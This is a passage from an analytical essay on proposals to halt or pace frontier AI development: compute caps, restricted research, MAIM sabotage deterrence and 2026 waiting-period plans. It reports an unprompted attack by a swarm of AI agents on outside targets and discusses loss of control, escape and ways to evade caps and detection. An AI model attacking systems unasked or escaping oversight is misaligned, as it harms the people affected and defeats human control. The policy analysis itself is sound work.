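| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

After about 18 months, a legal run would be equivalent to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount of compute originally used to train gpt-oss-120B. The last column matters more for enforcement because it shows that after a little over four years, a developer could match the largest run the treaty first allowed with less than 10^22 FLOP, without having to tell anybody.

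The limit on chips would weaken at the same pace. By the treaty's figures, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Allowing for time spent waiting for data, assume they run at half that speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take four years, so an owner of 16 chips could hardly break the cap in secret. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take 15 days.

An agency could offset the gains by cutting the cap to a third of its level every year, as Aguirre's plan would permit. But the cap would then fall to about 10^22 FLOP after four years, and inspectors would have to watch groups of far fewer than 16 chips to enforce it. The cap would also catch more and more small, specialised models that nobody considers dangerous.

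The other option is to slow the gains. If restrictions on research cut *g* from 3 to 1.2, a hundredfold gain would take about 25 years instead of four. If automated research raised *g* to 10, it would take two years. Real gains are less regular, since some improvements help only large runs and others arrive in jumps, but the arithmetic explains why MIRI's researchers proposed more than a compute cap. Scher and colleagues expected part of the erosion to happen before any agreement took effect, so models trained at their threshold would be more capable than 2025 models of the same size, perhaps much more.

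### What counts as restricted research

Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty lists five kinds of restricted research. The examples on the right are not part of the treaty.

| Restricted research | Example |
|---|---|
| Better methods of creating frontier models that raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | A training algorithm that needs half the computing power |
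| Training methods that are distributed over many sites or suited to consumer hardware | A way to train one large model on thousands of home computers |
| AI paradigms beyond machine learning | A general reasoning program that people write by hand |
| Advances in making AI chips or their components | A denser memory for AI chips |
| Design of faster or more efficient AI chips | A chip that does more arithmetic per watt |

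Some of these bans would slow the erosion of the cap, while others would protect inspectors' ability to enforce it. The ban on distributed training is the clearest example of the second kind. Distributed training doesn't necessarily make models more capable, but if developers could train a frontier model on ordinary computers in thousands of homes, monitoring large data centres would do little to show whether they were complying with the cap.

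The treaty's list is in some ways the reverse of ControlAI's rule. ControlAI exempts hand-written systems because people can understand them, whereas the treaty restricts research into alternatives to machine learning because one of them might lead to superintelligence with little computing power. The treaty also restricts chip design by people, while ControlAI's rule leaves out chip design even when an AI does it. The treaty restricts new optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, whether people or AI agents devise them.

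This approach avoids having to specify how much of the work people must do, which is a difficulty for both the scientists' red lines and ControlAI's rule. An inspector who finds a forbidden algorithm does not have to work out whether a person or an AI devised it. However, the approach bars people as well as AI systems from doing the research.

A research division of the agency would classify each restricted research activity as either controlled or banned. States would have to monitor controlled research within their borders and open it to the division for review. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Article VIII contains no test for choosing between the two categories. The division would set the boundary, answer researchers' questions about it and move it as circumstances changed.

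The first category exempts methods that leave a trained model's weights unchanged, such as prompting, which means writing better instructions for the model. Without this exemption, millions of ordinary users could break the treaty by improving their prompts. The exemption also allows real gains in ability, because developers improve their agents partly by giving them better instructions.

### Useful research and the need for judgement

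Such a ban would also restrict a great deal of useful work. A method that halved the electricity a hospital needs to run its diagnostic model would be restricted if it also changed how developers train frontier models. A more efficient chip would be restricted too, even if its designer only wanted to lower power bills. The council's exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles are in the article on training, so they would allow a hospital to train a large model but not necessarily to develop a better way to train it.

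Safety research is at risk as well, because some safety methods are also training methods that make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers and much better at following instructions. The agency could fund work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability (understanding how they work inside), but a researcher with a new method that had both effects would have to wait for the agency to decide which mattered more.

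Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted at research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement. That fairly describes the purpose, but the categories in the book's treaty are wide, and how narrow they are in practice would depend on how much research the agency classed as merely controlled. The system's flexibility is a better answer to concerns about breadth. The agency can take questions from researchers, reclassify their work and allow specific exceptions, and people could keep using existing AI for permitted purposes.

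The drafters also cite two US precedents, the laws that have long kept some nuclear research secret and the hundreds of secrecy orders placed on patents related to cryptography. These precedents show that governments can restrict research, but they are weak evidence that a restriction this broad would survive a court challenge. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy was compatible with freedom of speech. The treaty's ban on teaching and publishing would raise the same question for a field with far more researchers.

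Scher and colleagues concede that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, and that theirs would give up beneficial AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has no reason to accept the same drawbacks, even if the ban's terms were better defined.

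If one accepts the premise, the need for judgement is not a decisive objection, because every version of the ban requires it. ControlAI would leave much of it to courts after the event. MIRI's treaty gives it to a technical agency in advance, which makes it easier for researchers to find out whether an experiment is legal but also gives the agency a lot of power. If the agency thinks delay would endanger security, its director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted number of chips or the boundaries of restricted research, which could outlaw a laboratory's main project overnight. The change lapses unless the council approves it within 30 days.

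### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues would maintain the halt until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, which they think may take decades. The hardest requirement is to solve alignment well enough to trust a superintelligence, and somebody would have to decide when scientists had done that. The 2025 statement is more specific about whose judgment counts, requiring scientific consensus and public support, but it appoints no one to measure either. ControlAI's 20 years are a minimum, and Miotti said the number was a way to make planners check whether their measures would hold for that long.

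The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty would use the same procedure to raise its limits as to lower them. The agency's technical staff would propose a new threshold, and if the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting could adopt it. Taken by itself, this procedure makes it easier to relax the cap for everyone than to exempt a single medical model, which requires two-thirds. That is odd in a treaty whose drafters most fear relaxing the cap by mistake.

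### If AI can already do the research

MIRI's plans assume that states act early. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt progress before anyone built a system able to automate AI research, and cited forecasts that such a system would arrive between 2028 and 2033. They believed their agreement would work if states adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Because they saw no political will for an immediate halt, they also described a staged version that builds up to the full agreement from present conditions. Each stage would take time, and by April 2026 Anthropic's agents were already designing their own experiments. The book's treaty comes with advice against smaller steps that only keep open the option of a later shutdown, since its drafters doubt that the danger will become much clearer in time.

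On paper, much of MIRI's ban would still apply once AI can do research. An AI that worked on a better training algorithm would be doing restricted research, just as a person would. ControlAI's rule would also apply, and a developer would have to stop using its AI agents for research on the first day. But neither ban removes the abilities of existing models. The MIRI agreement allows people to keep running them, and a model that can do research keeps that ability when it is used to answer customers' questions.

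The training cap would become even less effective. AI research consists largely of reading, reasoning and writing code, which an AI does through inference, the running of a trained model. An inspector who checks only that a data centre is not training a large model would see nothing wrong. The experiments can also be small. If other chips ran the AI researchers, 16 unmonitored H100s at half speed could complete about 250 test runs of 10^21 FLOP each in a year. Each run would be far below the reporting threshold, but the treaty's definition of a training run includes large searches over many settings, so inspectors who knew about the tests might count them together.

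Enforcement would suffer too, because it relies partly on the scarcity of human experts. The treaty's inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. The drafters cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a vast computing budget. An agency can keep in touch with a group that small. Once a downloadable model can do the same work, anyone with enough chips can run it in place of a human expert.

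The ban would still limit the scale of the work. A secret project with 16 chips could run only a few capable AI researchers at a time and test their ideas only on small models, whose results do not always hold for large ones. A frontier developer has thousands of times as many chips and can test an idea at full size. As long as inspectors could find the large data centres and see what ran there, recursive self-improvement elsewhere would be slow at first. But each discovery would reduce the computing power needed for the next, so the 16-chip limit would have to fall too.

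## Fully automated AI research as grounds for sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to deter states from handing their AI research over to AI in a bid for dominance. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage such a project has little reason to begin. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They doubted that states would keep to a treaty banning research, because militaries want the hazardous capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

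### What an intelligence recursion is

Hendrycks and colleagues define an "intelligence recursion" as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies were already doing in 2025. They prefer the term to "recursive self-improvement" because the older phrase suggests a single AI editing itself, while they mean a population of AIs that together design the next generation. This case is the core of their definition, whereas the Beijing scientists needed an extra sentence about new systems to cover it.

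Their illustration starts with one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. If its developer makes 10,000 copies, together they do the work of a million researchers, whereas a frontier company employs thousands. A million no longer looks far-fetched. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as it does today. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

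Hendrycks and colleagues calculate a workforce of a million AI researchers, but base their argument on an overall speed-up of only ten. They don't explain the drop, but their argument doesn't need the larger number, because a tenfold speed-up already fits a decade of AI development into a year. The lower figure is also much easier to defend, because a million AI researchers would have to share one developer's chips for their experiments, and many would duplicate each other's work. As Chan and colleagues point out, large training runs can take three months or more, and extra researchers do not necessarily make them shorter.

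Even a tenfold speed-up would quickly turn a small lead into a large one. If one country is six months ahead of another and only the leader speeds up, then a year later the leader will have made ten years of progress at the old pace and the other country one, so the lead will have grown from six months to nine and a half years.

### From recursion to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a recursion threatens rivals whether or not the state that starts it keeps control. If the state does keep control, it could gain what they call a strategic monopoly, in which even nuclear weapons no longer protect anyone else. They consider loss of control the default outcome of a recursion at full speed, because safeguards for present models are unreliable and nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster.

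They then argue that no great power would accept either outcome. States have considered drastic action over smaller shifts in power. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme. Rivals would also be able to act, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

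If all this is true, a government that wants to start a recursion should expect to lose the project before finishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think the superpowers are already in this standoff and that it needs no treaty, but they want states to maintain it deliberately.

That maintenance includes an escalation ladder, an agreed understanding of how responses grow more severe. The steps run from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities. A state that understands the ladder is less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war, and it has a chance to back down at each step. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical strikes to be unnecessary, but still advise building data centres far from cities.

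The paper is less exact about what would trigger sabotage. It refers to "destabilizing" AI projects, with a recursion as the main example, but gives no threshold. Soon afterward, in a post on X, Hendrycks gave thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) likewise wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves. Each rival would decide for itself whether this had happened, because no court or agency would make that ruling.

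Hendrycks and colleagues would allow fully automated AI research once relations between the powers have improved, provided the recursion is slow and under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits. The trigger therefore depends on who runs the research and how fast it proceeds, as well as on whether AI does all of it.

### Why retaliation would not be enough

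Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, while MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case in a formula. Suppose a first strike has a probability *π* of disarming the enemy and winning a prize worth *V*. The attacker loses *I* whether or not the strike succeeds, and also suffers destruction *D* if it fails. Attacking is better than waiting only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. When the enemy is almost certain to be able to strike back, *π* is close to zero, so hardly any prize is large enough to justify an attack.

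A state that stays out of an AI race has no such protection. If the leader succeeds, it dominates that state, and if the leader loses control, that state suffers the same ruin as everyone else. If ruin is equally likely whoever leads, *D* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so fear of catastrophe no longer deters any state from racing. Racing is then worthwhile whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*.

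Sabotage can restore some restraint. If rivals would stop any racing project with probability *q*, racing is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than *I*/(*π*(1 − *q*)). A 50% chance of being stopped doubles the required prize, and a 90% chance makes it ten times as large. When the prize is world dominance, *q* has to be very high to deter racing, so rivals must notice recursive self-improvement early and be able to halt it.

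### How fast a recursion would run

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI researcher David Abecassis wrote that a recursion might plausibly run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Even if it took months, he argued, waiting for it to begin would mean reacting at the last possible moment, when little separates acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software, from a decisive weapon.

Hendrycks and Khoja took the first objection to assume a recursion lasting days to weeks. They replied that under most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. If it proved too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would move to earlier red lines, enforced through the inspections that MAIM is supposed to encourage.

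Evidence from 2026 is closer to their estimate, though it is thin. Chan and colleagues use a quantity called *r*, which is above 1 if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9, using historical data on three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held up the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at the 2026 pace would then take about five weeks.

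The projection could be far too fast. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. An average also does not rule out a sudden breakthrough.

A rival's options depend on how much time is left after it notices a recursion. Suppose a government needs six months to be confident that a recursion is under way and three more to agree on a response. If the pace of research takes 18 months to rise tenfold, the government can act halfway through, but if the whole recursion takes three months, it will be over before the government is sure that it has begun. Once research is ten times faster, each month of delay also gives the leader as much progress as ten months did at the old pace.

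A very slow recursion would create a different problem for MAIM. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, so its rivals would have less reason to attack. Sabotage makes most sense if a recursion is slow enough for rivals to detect in time but fast enough to threaten them. Delaney expects a takeoff over months to years to meet both conditions.

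### Seeing the line crossed

Even if recursive self-improvement is slow, the threat of sabotage will not deter it if rivals cannot tell that it has started. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast automated AI research with a nuclear attack, which is sudden and unmistakable. AI research becomes automated gradually, and a developer could proceed in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. The developer might also hide its data centres or spread the work over many sites. Even if a foreign government could observe the whole project, it might not be able to judge how dangerous the models were.

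In a comment under their article, someone who evidently worked on *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research is a clear enough line, and that spies could detect it. At the time, AI companies had poor security and there were few frontier data centres. The commenter concedes that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence and that states will eventually have to deal with the problem.

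Chan and colleagues are less confident about detection. They warn that substantial automation could occur without anyone outside the company seeing it, because developers use their new systems internally first. Satellite photos of a data centre can't show whether people or AIs choose the experiments.

Inspections could reveal what spies miss, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis found this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to attack when a line is crossed if it needs the inspections to know whether the line has been crossed. It would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI, which looks more like blackmail than self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway, so deterrence can begin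 with imperfect information and add inspections later. But a rival with good security could refuse the inspections and leave other states to act on guesswork.

### Attacking too early

Poor information can also lead to an attack on a project that was never a threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, made this one of their main objections to MAIM. Mazarr restated their case in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that there is no obvious threshold for an attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

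Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might attack too early, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened states with poor information would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least make their behaviour more predictable.

That is a good answer about motives, but a declared trigger also changes what governments prepare to do. If military doctrine calls for action against fully automated research, a mistaken report that humans are no longer involved in the research becomes a reason to attack. The ladder limits the harm from such a mistake because its first steps are spying and covert interference, but the mistake matters far more if the response starts higher up.

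Sabotage might have to start at a higher level of escalation if data centres become much more secure. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that better security and surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable. For a similar reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Such an agreement would deliberately leave companies exposed to foreign governments, and a state that didn't trust its rivals would find it hard to accept.

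### Would the lead be decisive, and would sabotage stop it?

Wildeford and Delaney also questioned whether the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and it could probably have stolen American models. A country might also protect its nuclear weapons well enough to deter an opponent with better AI.

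The commenter answers that a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability if research speeds up, as in the example of the six-month lead. In the commenter's view, theft does not refute MAIM, because stealing a model narrows the gap and so counts as sabotage.

Such a recursion could produce a large lead in AI, but the leading country would still have to turn it into a lead in weapons. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with many of its benefits taking years to pass through testing and manufacturing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence would easily overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. These arguments weaken the claim about dominance much more than the claim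 about loss of control, because a rival could have good reason to fear an escaped AI even if the country that built it never gained a military advantage.

Governments would still have to believe in the danger before they acted on it. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the most advanced models. This view could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI, but they think one would be especially likely if a rival's AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

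An attack also might not end the project. Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. If a model is damaged, developers can restore a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither stopped the other. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

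Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so a determined government may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state under threat would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less risky methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions. They still believe that no state facing such a response would race regardless of the consequences, but their defence of MAIM rests on a more modest claim than the original one, that rivals would disable any bid for dominance.

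Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down in response. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds. These are one researcher's judgements, but they illustrate how a conclusion can be probably false even when each premise is plausible.

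### Strategies without a trigger

Several recent proposals try to make AI competition safer without naming a point at which states should attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Because such promises are hard to trust, he would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and protection for infrastructure, so that neither side could expect to win with a sudden blow. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict progress.

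*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead considers how to reduce rivals' fear of the leading state. If that state can convince others that it would not use its power against them, they have less reason to start a preventive war. Delaney doubts that any promise made before a country became dominant would bind it afterwards, but he suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

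These strategies don't require proof that a recursion has begun, but they also do little to stop one. Reassurance and hardened infrastructure may protect a country from its rival's AI, but they do not protect it from an AI that has escaped its developer's control, and that danger was half of the original argument for sabotage.

### Precise and ambiguous lines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no country has tested the threshold. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has published exactly what the aircraft would have to do before NATO shot one down, but the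 uncertainty discourages them.

An ambiguous line can even be harder to exploit than a precise one. If a state promised to act only when a rival had 10,000 AI researchers, the rival could stop at 9,999. If the threat were vaguer, the rival would have to stay further from the line. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat to attack at "AGI" would be too vague to be useful, and they want states to keep discussing which developments would alarm them. If talks fail, an early act of sabotage can show where the line is.

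However, these comparisons cover only one kind of ambiguity. Both countries would know if a cyberattack had shut down the American power grid, but a developer's rivals may not know that it has automated its research. Vague legal standards also work partly because a court can hear evidence and decide what was reasonable, whereas under MAIM the threatened state is both judge and enforcer. Ambiguity about the punishment may strengthen deterrence, but ambiguity about the facts makes it more likely that one state will cross the threshold undetected or that another will attack by mistake.

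### What "fully" does to the trigger

The word "fully" makes the trigger clear in concept. Programmers can use coding assistants without giving anyone grounds for sabotage, which is an advantage over ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs. There is also no need to decide whether 60% or 80% automation is too much.

The trigger shares a weakness with the Beijing red line, since people may approve results without reading them. If AIs propose and run every experiment and ten employees sign off on the results unread each morning, the company effectively has a recursion, although its research is not literally fully autonomous. Hendrycks and Khoja describe human oversight during a recursion as "minimal", which is a looser condition than no oversight. A foreign intelligence agency might learn that ten people sign the approvals and still not know whether those approvals affect the research.

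A trigger at full automation also comes late. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A rival waiting for full automation would have had no grounds to act during that rise, even though the company was quickly gaining the systems and experience needed for recursive self-improvement. By the time the share reached 100%, AI systems that could do the research would already exist, and destroying a data centre would not destroy copies stored elsewhere.

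The line for sabotage could be set earlier, at the ability to run a recursion rather than at running one. *Superintelligence Strategy* already lists fully autonomous AI research among its critical capabilities. But Abecassis points out that companies could acquire this ability without aiming for it, since a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers also cannot predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and can improve it considerably after training. A line based on ability would therefore put much of ordinary frontier development at risk of sabotage.

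Abecassis would move the trigger for sabotage even earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, which rivals could monitor more easily. This would delay many of AI's benefits, and states would be threatening each other over the industry that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted them to keep building.

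## The speed of AI progress as the threshold in the 2026 pacing proposals

By 2026, a ban on AIs improving AIs would have stopped work that frontier developers did every day, while a trigger at full automation risked coming too late. Several proposals that year instead called for pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. Many came from the developers. Anthropic raised the idea in June, employees of the leading companies asked for the tools to pace development in July, and by the end of November the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed limits.

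### Limiting an activity and limiting a rate

A rate limit restricts how fast AI capabilities improve, whoever does the research, whereas a ban on automated research applies however fast progress is. If *C*(*t*) is the capability of a developer's best model in year *t*, on some agreed scale, a rate limit requires *C*(*t* + 1) − *C*(*t*) to be at most a fixed amount *R*.

A ban on fully automated research and a limit on the rate of progress can restrict different companies. Imagine a company that lets AI run all its research but has too few chips for experiments, so its models improve by only 10 points a year. At a competitor, people choose every experiment, but AI writes the code so quickly that the models improve by 40 points a year. The ban would stop only the first company, while a limit of 20 points a year would stop only its competitor.

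Which verdict is better depends on where the danger comes from. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argued in August 2026 that automated research could bring risks forward, leaving less time to prepare, and could also reduce human oversight. A rate limit deals with the lack of time, but not with a company whose models improve slowly and whose staff no longer understand how the AIs build them.

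A rate limit also delays capabilities without ruling any out. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. By that definition, almost anything that causes delay counts as pacing, including the compute caps and research bans that MIRI wanted. IFP calls the term vague for much the same reason. None of the main 2026 proposals gives a value for *R*, and the most concrete ones try to control speed by limiting something else.

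### The option to slow down

Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American) to give society and alignment research time to catch up. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the company wanted developers to create a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage the risks. Anthropic expected a pause by a single company to achieve little because well-funded competitors would continue.

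That condition compares how fast AI improves with how fast society adapts. Nobody has a measure of how fast society adapts, so the condition isn't yet a threshold. Anthropic considered it essential to a credible pause to establish what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would adjudicate, but it still had to settle these points with others. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company planned a wider debate among policymakers and researchers about how likely recursive self-improvement was and how verification might work.

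In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to prepare the technology and institutions for pacing automated AI development, in case that became necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz put the number of signatories at 1,224 a day after publication, and IFP put it at over 1,300 in August. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. An early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, suggested that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Senior staff seem to have signed at a higher rate, so the letter reflects their views more than those of the whole workforce.

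The signatories set no threshold, named nobody to judge whether developers had crossed one, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. That wording helped the letter attract signatures, because people who disagreed about when to slow down could still agree to prepare for a slowdown. OpenAI came closer to setting a trigger when it endorsed the letter. It said that acceleration might one day be so high that the world would need to pace AI, but it did not specify a level.

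Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter badly understated the danger. In his view, phrases such as "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, although neither would help once recursive self-improvement was well under way. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was too soft in places but thought a blunter letter would have had fewer signatories. He also argued that governments must develop ways to slow AI before they need them, since there may be no time later.

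### Moving resources to other work

IFP's August report proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a developer exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers, building new applications, making automated research safer, or helping society withstand its effects.

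This would make slowing down much cheaper. A company that simply paused would still pay for its idle chips, whereas under IFP's plan those chips could earn money. IFP also expects that paced research could still be much faster than research in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in hacking ability, and IFP's example of what pacing should prevent is a jump like that every day. The report doesn't specify a speed more precisely than this.

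The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for AI testing, would later set the thresholds in guidelines drafted with advice from companies and outside experts. As evidence, IFP wants developers to publish records of how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, how often people check each type of task, and how quickly the models are improving.

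Even with thresholds, the plan would require little. A breach would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources, and IFP does not ask companies or the government to commit to any particular guidelines. IFP hopes that safety work would allow automated research to resume, but gives no test for when it could. The permitted uses also overlap with the restricted ones, since running existing models can itself be research and some safety methods make models more capable.

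The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 and described by IFP, is more definite, although it would only require a report. A developer would have to report a model, even one used only internally, that had shown without prompting that it could automate or materially accelerate AI research, including in ways that might bring more capable systems much sooner. The trigger is an ability, but the bill explains its importance by its effect on the speed of AI progress.

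### A wait before each model helps to build the next

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

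Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with resident supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step is explicitly a rate limit, but Amodei gave no figure and did not define "unchecked".

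The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is more specific. It outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would require a developer that has trained a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to improve future frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

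| Question about the trigger | Answer in the waiting-period proposal |
|---|---|
| What does it count? | The capability of a new frontier model |
| Where does the threshold lie? | At "significantly greater" capabilities |
| What evidence shows it? | A comparison between models, by a method still to be chosen |
| Who decides? | A qualified agency could lengthen the wait; who compares the models is left open |
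| What follows? | The developer may not use the model to make future frontier models more capable |
| What ends the response? | The passage of perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency extends the wait |

Amodei's November essay uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly than Anthropic did in June, when the company reserved the term for an AI that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, which it said had not yet happened. The essay applies the term to any use of AI to improve the next generation, including code that filters training data. It uses "full RSI" for a chain of AIs that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A law that banned recursive self-improvement in the essay's broader sense would ban ordinary AI-assisted research.

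The proposed wait temporarily forbids only the use of a new model for capability research, so it does not require anyone to measure the speed of progress. It still limits how fast recursive improvement can run. If each model in a chain needs the help of the one before it, a 60-day wait allows at most about six new models a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however quickly the AIs could design each successor. The wait does not limit the size of each improvement.

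Unlike most triggers for AI research, this one starts a wait with a clear end. The developer doesn't have to convince anyone that the model is safe, which avoids a long dispute but also means the wait can end while testers are still worried. Amodei addresses that case separately by proposing that the government be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk.

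A working rule would also need to define when the clock starts and which models it covers. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, posted on the forum LessWrong nearly three weeks before Amodei's essay, annawang (2026) proposed starting the clock when a developer sends an auditor a hash of a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a hash is a short code that identifies those weights. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would initially last ten days and might later rise to 90.

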